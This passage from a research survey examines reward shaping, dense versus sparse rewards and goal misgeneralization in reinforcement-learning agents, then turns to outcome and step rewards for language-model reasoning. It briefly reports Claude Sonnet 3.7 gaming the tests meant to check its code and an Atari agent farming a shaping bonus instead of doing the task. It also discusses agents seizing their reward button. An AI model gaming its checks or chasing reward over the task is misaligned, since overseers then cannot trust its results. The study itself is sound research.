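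$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s).$$

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the ranking of the actions does not change. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), shaping in the undiscounted case must add up to zero around any closed loop. A bonus for stepping nearer without a penalty for stepping away fails this test. Ng and colleagues also show that the potential-based form is necessary unless the designer knows more about the environment. Any other extra reward, apart from rescaling, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

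Van Roy's chess agent got 0.2 for every piece it captured. Suppose the extra reward came instead from a potential equal to 0.2 times the number of captures so far, and zero once the game is over. The agent would still get 0.2 at each capture, but when the game ended it would get a penalty equal to the sum of those rewards. If it captured ten pieces and lost, its total reward would be −1, which is correct for a loss.

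The corridor's bonus of plus or minus 0.1 already has the potential-based form, with Φ equal to −0.1 times the distance to the coin. The gap was still 2α instead of α because the time limit stops the episode before the change in potential can cancel. When the coin is in cell 0, the agent that goes right starts with a potential of −0.5 and ends ten cells from the coin, with a potential of −1.

*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) derives the leftover term for episodes of fixed length and concludes that maximizing the shaped return is then not the same as maximizing the original one. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require the potential to be zero where a time limit cuts off an episode, as well as at the goal. In the corridor, this correction adds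 1 to the final step of the agent that went right, so it ends with 0.5 instead of −0.5. The gap is α again:

| Reward | Fetch the coin | Go right | Pace for 100 steps | Gap between fetching and going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin only | 1 | 1 − α | 0 | α |
| Plus 0.1 nearer, minus 0.1 away | 1.5 | 1.5 − 2α | 0 | 2α |
| Plus 0.1 nearer, no penalty | 1.5 | 1.5 − 1.5α | 5 | 1.5α |
| Potential-based, zero at every ending | 1.5 | 1.5 − α | 0.5 | α |

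In the bottom row, every return is exactly 0.5 higher than in the top row.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes a drawback of this correction. Once all final potentials are zero, every episode that misses the goal has the same return. An agent that runs out of time one cell from the coin gets 0.5, the same as one that runs out of time at the other end of the corridor. The paper's method keeps nonzero final potentials to try to speed up learning, but this gives up the guarantee that the best policy is unchanged.

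Potential-based shaping is safe because it preserves the order of all policies by return, so it cannot rule out a wrong goal. If going right and fetching the coin earn the same return in training, they still earn equal returns after shaping. In Amin and Singh's terms, the original and shaped rewards are two representations of the same incentives. Their list of equivalent rewards does not include shaping because they consider only rewards that depend on a single state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends Ng and colleagues' result by identifying all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies. It also explains in general terms why combining behaviour from several tasks reduces ambiguity about a reward.

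### Learners that stop early

The guarantee applies to the best policies, but training usually stops before it finds one. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that shaping affects learning in the same way as changing the initial value estimates. He compares two learners that keep a table of estimated values for each action in each state. One receives potential-based shaping. The other receives only the plain reward, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state $s$. Given the same experiences, both tables change by the same amounts. Nearly all rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the values in a state, so the two learners also behave identically under those rules.

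Shaping of this kind therefore amounts to choosing a starting point for learning. This is close to Sutton and Barto's advice to put hints into the initial value estimates and leave the reward alone. Enough training removes the influence of the starting point, but a learner with limited training time may not train for long enough.

For example, suppose one designer of the corridor game bases the potential on the distance to the coin, another bases it on the distance to cell 10, and both set it to zero at every ending. When α is 0, their agents receive identical rewards at every step. When α is 0.01, the gap is 0.01 under both potentials, as the theorem requires, but the potentials push the agents in opposite directions in levels where the coin is on the left. With the second potential, an agent walking towards the coin loses 0.1 on each of its first four steps and then gets 1.9 on the fifth.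 If it gives up before the fifth step, it will learn to go right.

A good potential can help just as much. Suppose an agent receives only the coin reward and has already learned to step right nine times out of ten. In a level with the coin on the left, its chance of reaching the coin is about 1 in 59,000. Until it does, every attempt there earns 0, so its critic learns to predict 0 and there is no success to reinforce. With a potential based on the distance to the coin, every chance step to the left immediately earns 0.1. The agent can therefore learn much more from a distinguishing level when the reward is denser, provided that training includes such a level.

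Even a perfect potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent on a 25-by-25 grid and set the potential of each state to its true optimal value, so every optimal move earned a shaped reward of exactly 0 and every other move earned less. When all initial value estimates were 1, or all were −1, training did not converge within 100,000 steps. If the estimates start too high, the agent has to try every action before it can recognize the good ones. If they start too low, the first action it tries looks better than the rest, and the agent keeps repeating it even if it is a poor one. Starting at 0 worked much better, and a tiny offset from 0 worked better still.

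These results come from small problems where the learner can store a value for every state. Knox warns that designers often overlook this assumption when they call shaping safe. Designers also increasingly let the shaping change during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of such methods and finds that it is unresolved how the speed of these changes relates to the stability of learning. According to Müller and Kudenko, a potential that changes over time still leaves the best policies unchanged, but it is no longer equivalent to choosing initial values.

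Langosco and colleagues give another reason to use extra rewards. Earlier work by Singh and colleagues found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy for it. A designer with limited training resources may therefore be right to use a reward that would be wrong for a perfect learner.

### Paying for a difference that training already contains

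Potential-based shaping is only one kind of extra reward. Suppose the designer can compute any number $G(\tau)$ from the full record τ of an episode, including every observation and action. If a policy π produces the record τ with probability $p_\pi(\tau)$ in training, it earns on average

$$\sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau).$$

Two policies that behave identically in training have the same probabilities and therefore the same average, whatever $G$ is. No overseer can separate them by scoring what they do, however often or carefully. If the policies behave differently somewhere in training, at least one record is more likely under one of them, and a reward for that record separates them. (A reward computed from the agent's internal workings would be an exception, since it would not depend on behaviour alone.)

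In the corridor with α at 0, the episode ends at the coin, so an agent that fetches the coin and one that goes right have no chance to behave differently. They would have one if the corridor extended to cell 12, the coin stayed in cell 10, the agent could stand still, and the episode ran for the full 100 steps even after the agent took the coin. An agent that only wants the coin would then stop in cell 10, while an agent that goes right would pick up the coin and continue to cell 12. Both would still earn 1, because the terminal reward doesn't depend on what happens after the agent takes the coin.

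The designer can now add a reward of 0.1 at the end for standing where the coin was. Fetching the coin then earns 1.1 and going right earns 1, a gap of 0.1 even though the coin has never moved. A penalty for each step beyond the coin would also work, so it matters what the designer rewards, not how often. The bonus can be small because the two policies earned the same return without it. It only has to be large enough that training does not stop while the agent is still 0.1 short of the best return. The regret theorems deal with this same slack.

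This extra reward rules out the goal of going right, but an agent whose goal is to walk to cell 10 and stop there also earns 1.1. The designer would have to find another difference in behaviour to rule out that goal, and here there is none until the coin moves.

The simulated robot that has to climb a mountain in the east is a more practical case. Scoring each stride rules out exploiting the simulator, because the exploit looks nothing like walking. But a robot whose goal is to climb the mountain may take exactly the same strides as one whose goal is to go east. Supporters of step rewards are therefore right about shortcuts that are visible in training, but their argument does not extend to goals that have not yet led to different behaviour.

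The designer has to know which difference to reward for this remedy to work. A bonus for an irrelevant difference would also break the tie, possibly in favour of the wrong goal. Adding distinguishing levels requires less of this knowledge, because the original reward for the coin already favours the right policy in those levels.

### What the bits are about

Another argument for dense rewards starts from the amount of information they carry. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$, learning whether it succeeded provides on average

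$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5. At a success rate of 98%, it is about 0.14 bits, because the result is hardly ever a surprise.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) applies this to language models. These models first learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Each token can provide up to about 16 bits of information early in this training and perhaps 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it learns whether its answer was right, so it gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, the figure is a hundred times lower. Scoring partial success would raise the maximum information per answer, but Ord doubts that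 a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such a score.

More feedback can help an agent learn much faster. A lock with ten dials and five positions on each has 9,765,625 combinations. If the agent learns only whether the lock opened, it needs almost five million attempts on average. If it learns after each attempt which dials are right, it needs at most five. It finds the same combination in both cases. According to a research summary by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, feedback at the end of an episode is sometimes as efficient as feedback at every step and sometimes exponentially worse.

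These figures measure how much an agent can learn, but not what it learns about. For example, two agents in the corridor with α = 0.02 could both succeed 98% of the time. One fetches the coin wherever it is but slips and fails in a random 2% of episodes, so its failures are evidence about its skill. The other always goes right without slipping and fails only when the coin is on the left, so its failures are evidence about its goal. For someone who knows only their success rates, each result carries the same 0.14 bits.

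We can also count only the bits about the goal. Suppose an agent knows that the designer rewards either the coin or the right-hand end, and considers both equally likely. In a level with the coin in cell 10, both goals give the same rewards, so the agent learns nothing about which is correct. In a level with the coin in cell 0, it learns which is correct and gains 1 bit. Until the agent meets such a level, the expected information per episode is therefore α bits. Adding a reward for each step towards the designer's target lets the agent find out after one step instead of five, but it doesn't change this figure, because the share of episodes in which the agent can find out stays the same.

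A real learning algorithm adjusts its network gradually instead of eliminating hypotheses, so α bits is an optimistic estimate of how much training can teach an agent about its goal.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, uses a similar distinction to explain why reinforcement learning works well on language models despite providing few bits. Predicting text provides many bits, but most have little to do with any particular task, while a success signal provides at most one bit, all of it about succeeding at the task. As evidence, the post reports that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token works less well than reinforcement learning, although imitation provides far more bits.

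If this is right, a designer who adds a reward at every step could make learning worse, because most of the bits the agent receives would be about something other than the outcome. However, the post assumes for the sake of argument that the reward is perfectly specified, and it equates the task with what the reward measures in training. When the question is which goal the agent learns, the same objection applies to the success signal itself. In the corridor with α at 0, the one bit at the end of an episode is as much about reaching cell 10 as about reaching the coin.

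## Which goals agents took up, and whether frequent rewards changed them

Several agents have received correct rewards many times per episode and still learned a wrong goal, as we would expect from counting the bits of information those rewards give about the goal. Shah and colleagues describe three such agents.

### Wrong goals under frequent rewards

In Monster Gridworld, an agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It earns a reward of 1 for each apple and loses 1 each time a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Picking up a shield earns nothing. The monsters chase the agent and move slightly faster than it does, so the best plan is to collect shields until all the monsters are gone, then collect apples.

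The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested all of them over 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent does well whether it favours shields all the time or only in danger. Later in an episode, a trained agent has often destroyed every monster, and shields become useless. The agents trained on 25-step episodes still kept collecting them at the expense of apples. The agents trained on 100-step episodes, which had encountered the monster-free grid during training, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes and picked up the useless shields only about as often as a randomly moving agent would.

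The first group's error did not come from too little training, since each agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, or 120 million episodes of 25 steps. Shah and colleagues point out that the rewards contained the information needed to separate the two goals, because apples always earned something and shields never did. But ignoring this difference reduced the agent's reward very little while a monster was chasing it. The error was also partial, as the agents' behaviour lay somewhere between always favouring shields and favouring them only when monsters were present.

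Tree Gridworld has an even simpler reward, 1 for each tree that the agent chops. The grid has room for ten trees. If $n$ trees are left, and $n$ is below ten, a new one appears at each step with probability

$$\max\left(10^{-6},\ 0.3\,\frac{\ln(1+n)}{\ln 11}\right).$$

The chance that a new tree grows is about 29% with nine trees left, 9% with one left and one in a million with none. To keep a steady supply, an agent should therefore stop chopping when trees become scarce.

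Shah and colleagues ran 256 copies of this world without ever resetting them, and the agent learned as it went. At first it rarely chopped anything. As it improved, it cut down every tree in most of the copies and then earned almost nothing for a long time. It eventually learned to spare the last few trees, and by the end it chopped readily only when at least seven were standing. In other runs, with the minimum regrowth rate set to zero, the forest never came back.

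Until the forest collapsed, chopping faster had always increased the agent's reward, so its experience fitted "chop as fast as possible" as well as "chop sustainably". The agent had never seen a forest run out, so it is hard to tell whether it had learned the wrong goal or merely lacked experience. Either way, the immediate reward for every tree did not prevent the mistake. The agent corrected itself only after its own behaviour had produced the situation that distinguished the two goals, and only where the damage was reversible.

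Another research team had built the third agent to learn by watching others. It has to visit coloured spheres in a 3D landscape, in an order that changes with every episode. It gains reward for each correct sphere, loses reward for each wrong one, and observes its past reward. During training, a partner bot that visits the spheres in the right order is often present for part of the episode. The agent learned to follow this bot and to remember the order after it left.

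For the test, Shah and colleagues replaced the bot with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it from one wrong sphere to the next, losing reward, and did far worse than a random policy. The agent could observe these losses, and it could have stopped following and tried other spheres. But the bot in training had always been right, so the agent had no practice in abandoning a bot that led it to lose reward. The original designers had also trained the agent's network to predict the bot's relative position, which may have made the bot especially easy to follow, but Shah and colleagues did not test that.

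The two gridworlds were built to produce this failure, so they provide little evidence of how common it is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this about many of their examples. The agent with the partner bot is stronger evidence because its designers were not trying to mislead it.

### Simpler or denser proxies

Langosco and colleagues expect that when several goals fit the reward equally well, agents will favour those that are simpler or denser than the intended one. Their idea about density comes from 2010 work by Singh and colleagues, which compares training with evolution. Evolution favours people who leave many descendants, but most people care more about food and love, which come up far more often in life than having children does.

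One test case is Keys and Chests, a game where only opening chests earns reward and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. This delay lowered its discounted reward. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys pictured in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

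Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to collect keys because keys are a less sparse goal than chests. The numbers of keys and chests give this explanation only weak support. With ten keys and twenty chests, an agent can collect ten keys and open ten chests, so an agent that plays well does each equally often. The difference could still matter early in training, because the agent needs a key before it can open a chest, and an unskilled agent may find a key without ever getting it to a chest.

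Another explanation is that the agents learned to collect objects because they were useful in training, regardless of how dense the rewards were. Keys were scarce in the training mazes, so each additional key let the agent open one more chest. A shield was similarly useful in the first 25 steps of Monster Gridworld. In both games, the agent kept collecting the object after it had stopped being useful. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports a result that fits this explanation. Agents trained only in mazes with ten keys and three chests did not do well in mazes with three keys and ten chests, where keys were scarce. However, they had never practised in such mazes, so a lack of skill could also explain the result.

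How well does density account for the other wrong goals? The table gives a rough count.

| Task | Intended goal | Goal the agent pursued | Did the wrong goal offer success more often in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Fetch the coin | Go right | Yes, on almost every step |
| Partner bot | Visit spheres in order | Follow the partner | Yes, on almost every step |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | Earlier, but no more often for a good player |
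| Monster Gridworld | Favour shields only near monsters | Favour shields more generally | Hardly, since monsters were nearly always near |
| Tree Gridworld | Chop sustainably | Chop as fast as possible | No, both depend on the same trees |
| Cheese maze | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | No, once per episode for both |

The density hypothesis fits two of the six cases well, but even that fit depends on how the goals are described. "Go right" is dense and "reach the right-hand end" is sparse, though they lead to the same behaviour in ordinary levels. Similarly, "fetch the coin" is sparse, but "get closer to the coin" is as dense as "go right". The hypothesis therefore can't predict much until we can tell which description the network is likely to learn.

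A discussion post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, argues instead that agents tend to learn simple goals. A simple goal may need fewer of the network's parameters, which leaves the others free to take many values. With three parameters, for example, fixing one leaves a plane of solutions and fixing two leaves a line, and a search that adjusts the parameters step by step is more likely to reach the plane. On this account, the agent in Monster Gridworld learned to collect shields and apples because a rule that also checks for monsters is more complicated. Similarly, the agent in Tree Gridworld chopped indiscriminately before it learned to consider how many trees were left.

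The post reports no experiments and presents the idea as a guess. A commenter suggested that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than the number of solutions. If so, a rule that produces reward early could become established before the network has learned enough to represent the intended rule. The next experiment shows that it is also hard to predict what is simple for a network.

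### Yellow gems and red lines

Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, placed at random in a maze. They then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The mouse went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. In every training maze, colour and shape had both identified the goal at the same moment, so neither was a denser goal than the other.

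In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to test the obvious conclusion that the agent generalizes by colour and not by shape. They first noticed a flaw in the original test. The agent receives an image shrunk from 512 to 64 pixels on each side, which made lines disappear about half the time and gems only about 20% of the time. Their own version used pure colours, objects that stayed visible, and 5-by-5 mazes without dead ends. Their first agent still preferred the yellow gem.

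They then repeated the training 100 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the sequence of training mazes. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 mazes. Competent agents were easy to identify because they reached an object in about four steps, compared with 96 for a random agent. Choosing one object 80% of the time counted as a full preference, because an agent heading for one object accidentally steps on the other in about a fifth of the mazes.

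Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several equally competent agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the gem. The line's shape had not changed, so a preference for colour over shape cannot fully explain the agents' choices.

The explanation seems to be how computers store colours. An image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and pure yellow has high values in both the red and green grids. An agent can therefore learn to find the yellow line using only the green grid. On a black background, that agent can't detect a red line but can detect a yellow gem. An agent that relies on the red grid can detect a red line but not a green one. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green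 line, preferences split roughly evenly, and many agents didn't strongly favour either.

This explanation is incomplete. Agents that preferred green lines to red ones also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, but the first preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may also have learned something about shape. The mazes were also very simple, and the researchers expect that agents in more visually complex settings might show a real preference for colour or shape.

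In a further experiment, 512 agents were trained to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids. Only one both remained highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An experiment with five or ten agents would probably have missed it. The same reward and training procedure produced agents with different preferences, which complicates any attempt to say what goal a reward produces.

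A bonus for each step towards the yellow line is the same whichever grid an agent uses, so it could not have distinguished these agents.

### A mouse with several goals

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found that treating an agent as having one goal, as this discussion has so far, is too simple for at least one of Langosco and colleagues' mice. In that mouse's training mazes, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. Mini and colleagues examined 5,239 new mazes with the cheese outside this region, in which the mouse at some point had to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner.

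The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model based on three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close to the corner or to the point where the paths divided. Straight-line distance mattered even after the model accounted for the number of steps, so cheese that looked close attracted the mouse even if walls made the route long. The results were mostly similar for more than a dozen other mice trained with cheese regions of different sizes.

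Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network, which has 3.5 million parameters. About halfway through its calculation, it produces 128 grids of numbers, and they identified 11 by eye that tracked the cheese's position. They tested this by replacing the numbers in these 11 grids with numbers from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the dividing point in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The grids therefore carried mostly, but not only, information about the cheese.

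Raising a single number in one of these grids often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese there worked better, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese's location. Subtracting the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze made the mouse less interested in cheese, but adding that difference did not make it more interested.

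Training had therefore built machinery for finding cheese even in a mouse that sometimes runs past it to an empty corner. Judging by its behaviour, the mouse had learned both goals, and the layout of the maze affected which one it pursued. If that is common, a different reward might correct an agent by changing how strongly each goal influences it, without having to replace the wrong goal with the right one. Mini and colleagues studied only mice that others had already trained, so they could not see how the reward had produced this balance.

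### Does an agent pursue its reward?

Alexander Turner, who supervised the maze study, had already argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people misunderstand what reward does. He writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that it changes the network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations. The trained agent need not have reward as its goal, just as the mouse's goal is not the 10 points it gets for reaching the cheese.

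Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. He considers a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. While the robot is putting trash away, its network is probably processing information about trash and bins, so training strengthens whatever connects that information to the right movements. The robot may later learn that pressing the button causes the updates to its network. This knowledge alone gives it no reason to seize the button, because training has not strengthened any tendency to act in order to get the button pressed.

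The usual counterargument is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents whose goal is high reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies the reward. If the agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a red object, selection for reward is also selection for reaching red objects. This is the underdetermination argument again, with reward as another candidate goal, and it gives no reason to expect the intended goal either.

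Turner also argues that an intelligent agent that already cares about clearing trash would leave its own button alone, because it would foresee that pressing the button might make it stop caring about trash. This argument requires the agent to have acquired the goal of clearing trash before it understood the button, which is the order Turner expects. Turner's other argument concerns theorems which guarantee that some algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. These theorems assume that the agent explores thoroughly, but a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

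He limits the essay to algorithms that adjust a policy directly, such as the one Langosco and colleagues used. He has withdrawn an earlier claim that reward always strengthens the computations that came before it. He also accepts that agents may come to value reward to some extent. If an agent trains on many tasks, reward may be the only thing the tasks have in common, so all of them might strengthen the tendency to seek reward.

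Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, agrees with its central point that an agent pursuing reward is a substantial claim and not true by definition. He later added that this point is compatible with agents that do seek reward, and that he considers various forms of such behaviour very likely. He gave the example of the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7, which gamed the tests meant to check its code. According to Turner, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio went further in a talk, saying that trained policies would by default maximize reward even in unfamiliar situations. A commenter suggested that Bengio might have meant only that the training process searches for high-reward policies. Turner rejected this reading, but added that Bengio later appeared to retreat from the claim.

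The agent that followed the misleading bot is some evidence for Turner's view. It received its reward as an observation, so it could have pursued the reward, but it kept following the bot as its losses grew. However, it was a small network trained on one kind of task, so it is weak evidence about a system that knows how its training works and has been rewarded on thousands of different tasks.

The timing of rewards matters more in Turner's view than in an analysis of optimal policies. Two reward schedules can have the same best policy but deliver rewards while the network is doing different things. A reward at the coin follows whatever the agent was doing near the coin, while per-step rewards follow hundreds of ordinary moves. If training strengthens what the network was doing when a reward arrived, the two schedules could produce different agents even on the same levels.

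### How a dense reward could help or hurt

A sparse reward does not remain sparse inside a learner that uses a critic. In the method that Langosco and colleagues used, the basic learning signal for a step is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where $V$ is the critic's estimate of future reward. Apart from the reward $r_t$, this has the same form as potential-based shaping, with the critic's estimate as the potential. The algorithm credits an action with the signals from all the following steps, but with their settings it multiplies the weight by about 0.949 for each step of delay. A signal that arrives 100 steps later has only about 0.5% of the weight of an immediate one. Most of the credit for early moves in a long CoinRun level therefore comes from changes in the critic's estimate, well before the coin pays anything.

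The critic in CoinRun had learned to assign high value to the end of the level, regardless of where the coin was. Each step to the right could therefore produce a small positive signal from the critic itself. A bonus that a designer added for approaching the coin would compete with this signal, but it would depend on the coin's actual position. In a training level with the coin halfway along, the bonus would turn negative as soon as the agent ran past it. The critic would need many such levels before its estimates also fell after the agent passed the coin.

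Frequent rewards could also help in the maze by penalizing detours. A ten-step detour through the corner reduces the mouse's reward by only about 1%. If the designer also subtracts 0.1 for every step, the mouse loses about one more point on the same detour, compared with the 10 points it gets for the cheese. The incentive to skip the corner becomes roughly ten times as strong, provided that some training mazes have the cheese elsewhere. This calculation covers only the incentive, and no one has shown that the mouse would learn the right goal sooner.

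The same bonuses could also do harm. In CoinRun's ordinary levels, a bonus for approaching the coin rewards every step to the right, which directly strengthens the habit of going right. If agents do adopt dense proxies as goals, this would entrench the wrong goal more firmly than the coin reward alone does. And if the designer defines the bonus carelessly, the agent can come to prefer the bonus to the task, as the agent on the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge* did.

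Two studies of reward design show how people try to avoid this second problem. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022), a computer program calculates a reward for every state so that the agent learns quickly. It makes all the intermediate rewards negative, which prevents the agent from preferring them to the goal. Frequent rewards alone did not guarantee fast learning. An equally dense reward that made good actions worth barely more than bad ones worked much worse.

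*Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) keeps the reward sparse and changes the training environment to make learning easier. It compares this with adding shaping rewards, given either for getting closer to a goal or once for handling a resource. Agents trained in the altered environments performed better in testing on every task. Poorly chosen shaping rewards can also change the optimal policy, according to the paper. Both studies measure how well agents perform their tasks, which doesn't establish which goal the agents learned. An agent that has learned to collect keys can also perform well until it reaches a maze with too many of them.

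### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied how often a correct reward arrives, kept the training levels the same, and then tested which goal the agent learned, though several come close.

*SA-VLA* (2026) compares sparse and dense rewards for a model that controls a robot from images and instructions, using one fixed set of tasks whose spatial arrangement differs from the usual one. Dense rewards made training faster and smoother, including in tests without training on the specific task. The study suggests that dense rewards keep the model from overfitting to accidental behaviour during exploration. They may therefore reduce reliance on some proxies, but the experiment measures success and stability, and a robot can succeed more often by becoming more skilful without changing its goal.

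*From Sparse to Dense* (2025) tests a schedule inspired by how toddlers learn, in which rewards are sparse at first and dense later. In a cross-shaped maze, agents trained on this schedule reached goals in fewer steps than agents trained with other reward structures, even when the goals were in positions they had not seen in training. Agents that had learned to run to a fixed place should have done badly on those new positions, so the result is some evidence that these agents learned to seek the goal itself. However, the experiment didn't offer agents a choice between the goal and its old location, and the agents could also have done better because they were better at searching the maze.

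*Exploring Exploration* (2020) proposes a test for both children and reinforcement learning agents. Some explore a maze with a reward only at the goal, and others also find rewards along the way. The experimenters later block the best route, and all of them have to reach the same goal again. The researchers predict that those who had rewards along the way will take longer, because they learned to follow the rewarded path, and that some agents may never arrive. This prediction describes how a dense reward could become a proxy. But the goal doesn't move, so the test measures how flexibly an agent finds its way, and an agent could fail while still pursuing the right goal.

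Nait El Barj and Sautory's work with GPT-4 is perhaps the closest to a test of whether frequent rewards change an agent's goal, but their new reward included judgements from mazes with the cheese in other places. An improvement could therefore come from what the reward measured rather than how often the agent received it.

CoinRun would be a good place to run the missing experiment. One group of agents would earn reward only for the coin, and another would also earn a potential-based bonus for approaching it, which would leave the best policies unchanged. Both groups would train on the same levels, in separate runs with the coin moved in 0%, 0.5% and 2% of them. Researchers would then count how often each agent ran past a coin it could easily have reached. They would need many random seeds, given how much Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents differed under a single reward.

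If no coins were moved during training, the bonus could change the learned goal only through inductive bias, and the density hypothesis predicts that agents with the bonus would move right more persistently. If a few coins were moved, the bonus might instead help agents learn to turn back. The test would also need levels where both groups got past the obstacles equally well. Otherwise, agents with the bonus might collect more coins simply because they had learned to jump better.

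## Outcome and step rewards in language-model reasoning

Suppose a language model has to multiply 17 by 6 and writes "7×6 = 52, 60 + 52 = 102, so 17×6 = 102". The answer is right only because two errors cancel: 7×6 is 42, and 60 + 52 is 112. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so this solution gets full reward. A step reward scores each step and marks the first two as wrong.

Sound and unsound reasoning look different in training, unlike the rival goals in CoinRun's training levels, so a reward for steps can favour sound reasoning. But it is hard to find a grader that scores steps well enough to train on.

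### One reward for a whole solution

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, on questions with checkable answers. The model writes 16 solutions to each question. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and issues a reward for correctness. (A second reward checks only that the model has separated its reasoning from its answer.) The algorithm then compares each solution's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of all 16:

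$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Training makes a solution more probable if its $A_i$ is positive and less probable if its $A_i$ is negative. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, each right one has an $A_i$ of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

Every token in a solution has the same $A_i$. If the solution with the cancelling errors is one of the four, training reinforces "7×6 = 52" as strongly as the correct steps in the other three.

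### A score for each step

A *step-reward model*, or process reward model, is a second network that takes the question and the solution so far and estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. It learns from labelled steps. People can label them, but this is slow and expensive, especially when the work requires experts. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a cheaper method: a model completes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how many attempts reach the right answer.

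The cheaper step labels rate a step by how often the model goes on to reach the correct answer, which is not quite the same as whether the step is sound. If a model that has written "7×6 = 52" usually still answers 102 correctly, the labels will rate the faulty step as good. These labels are closer to an outcome reward spread over the steps.

Developers can use a step-reward model to choose among solutions that another model has written, and most of the early success came from this use. They can also use its scores as the reward when training the other model, which is where most of the later problems arose.

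### The first comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, using a language model with 70 billion parameters. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model gets wrong, and trace error, the share of right answers that come with at least one wrong step. People estimated the trace error by checking 200 right answers per model.

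The most outcome-based model was given five worked examples and then trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. The most process-based model was trained to imitate solutions written by people. In testing, each model generated 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers picked one by majority vote or with the help of a reward model.

| Training | How the researchers picked a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
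|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating people | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Outcome-reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating people | Outcome-reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating people | Step-reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on an outcome-reward model's scores | Outcome-reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
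| Imitating people, then reinforcement learning on a step-reward model's scores | Step-reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, the first two models were about equally accurate, but the one trained on right answers more often reached them through faulty reasoning. In one solution, it calculated how many face masks a man uses in two days by stating that "there are 2 days in a day", and still got the correct answer of 12. The size of the gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

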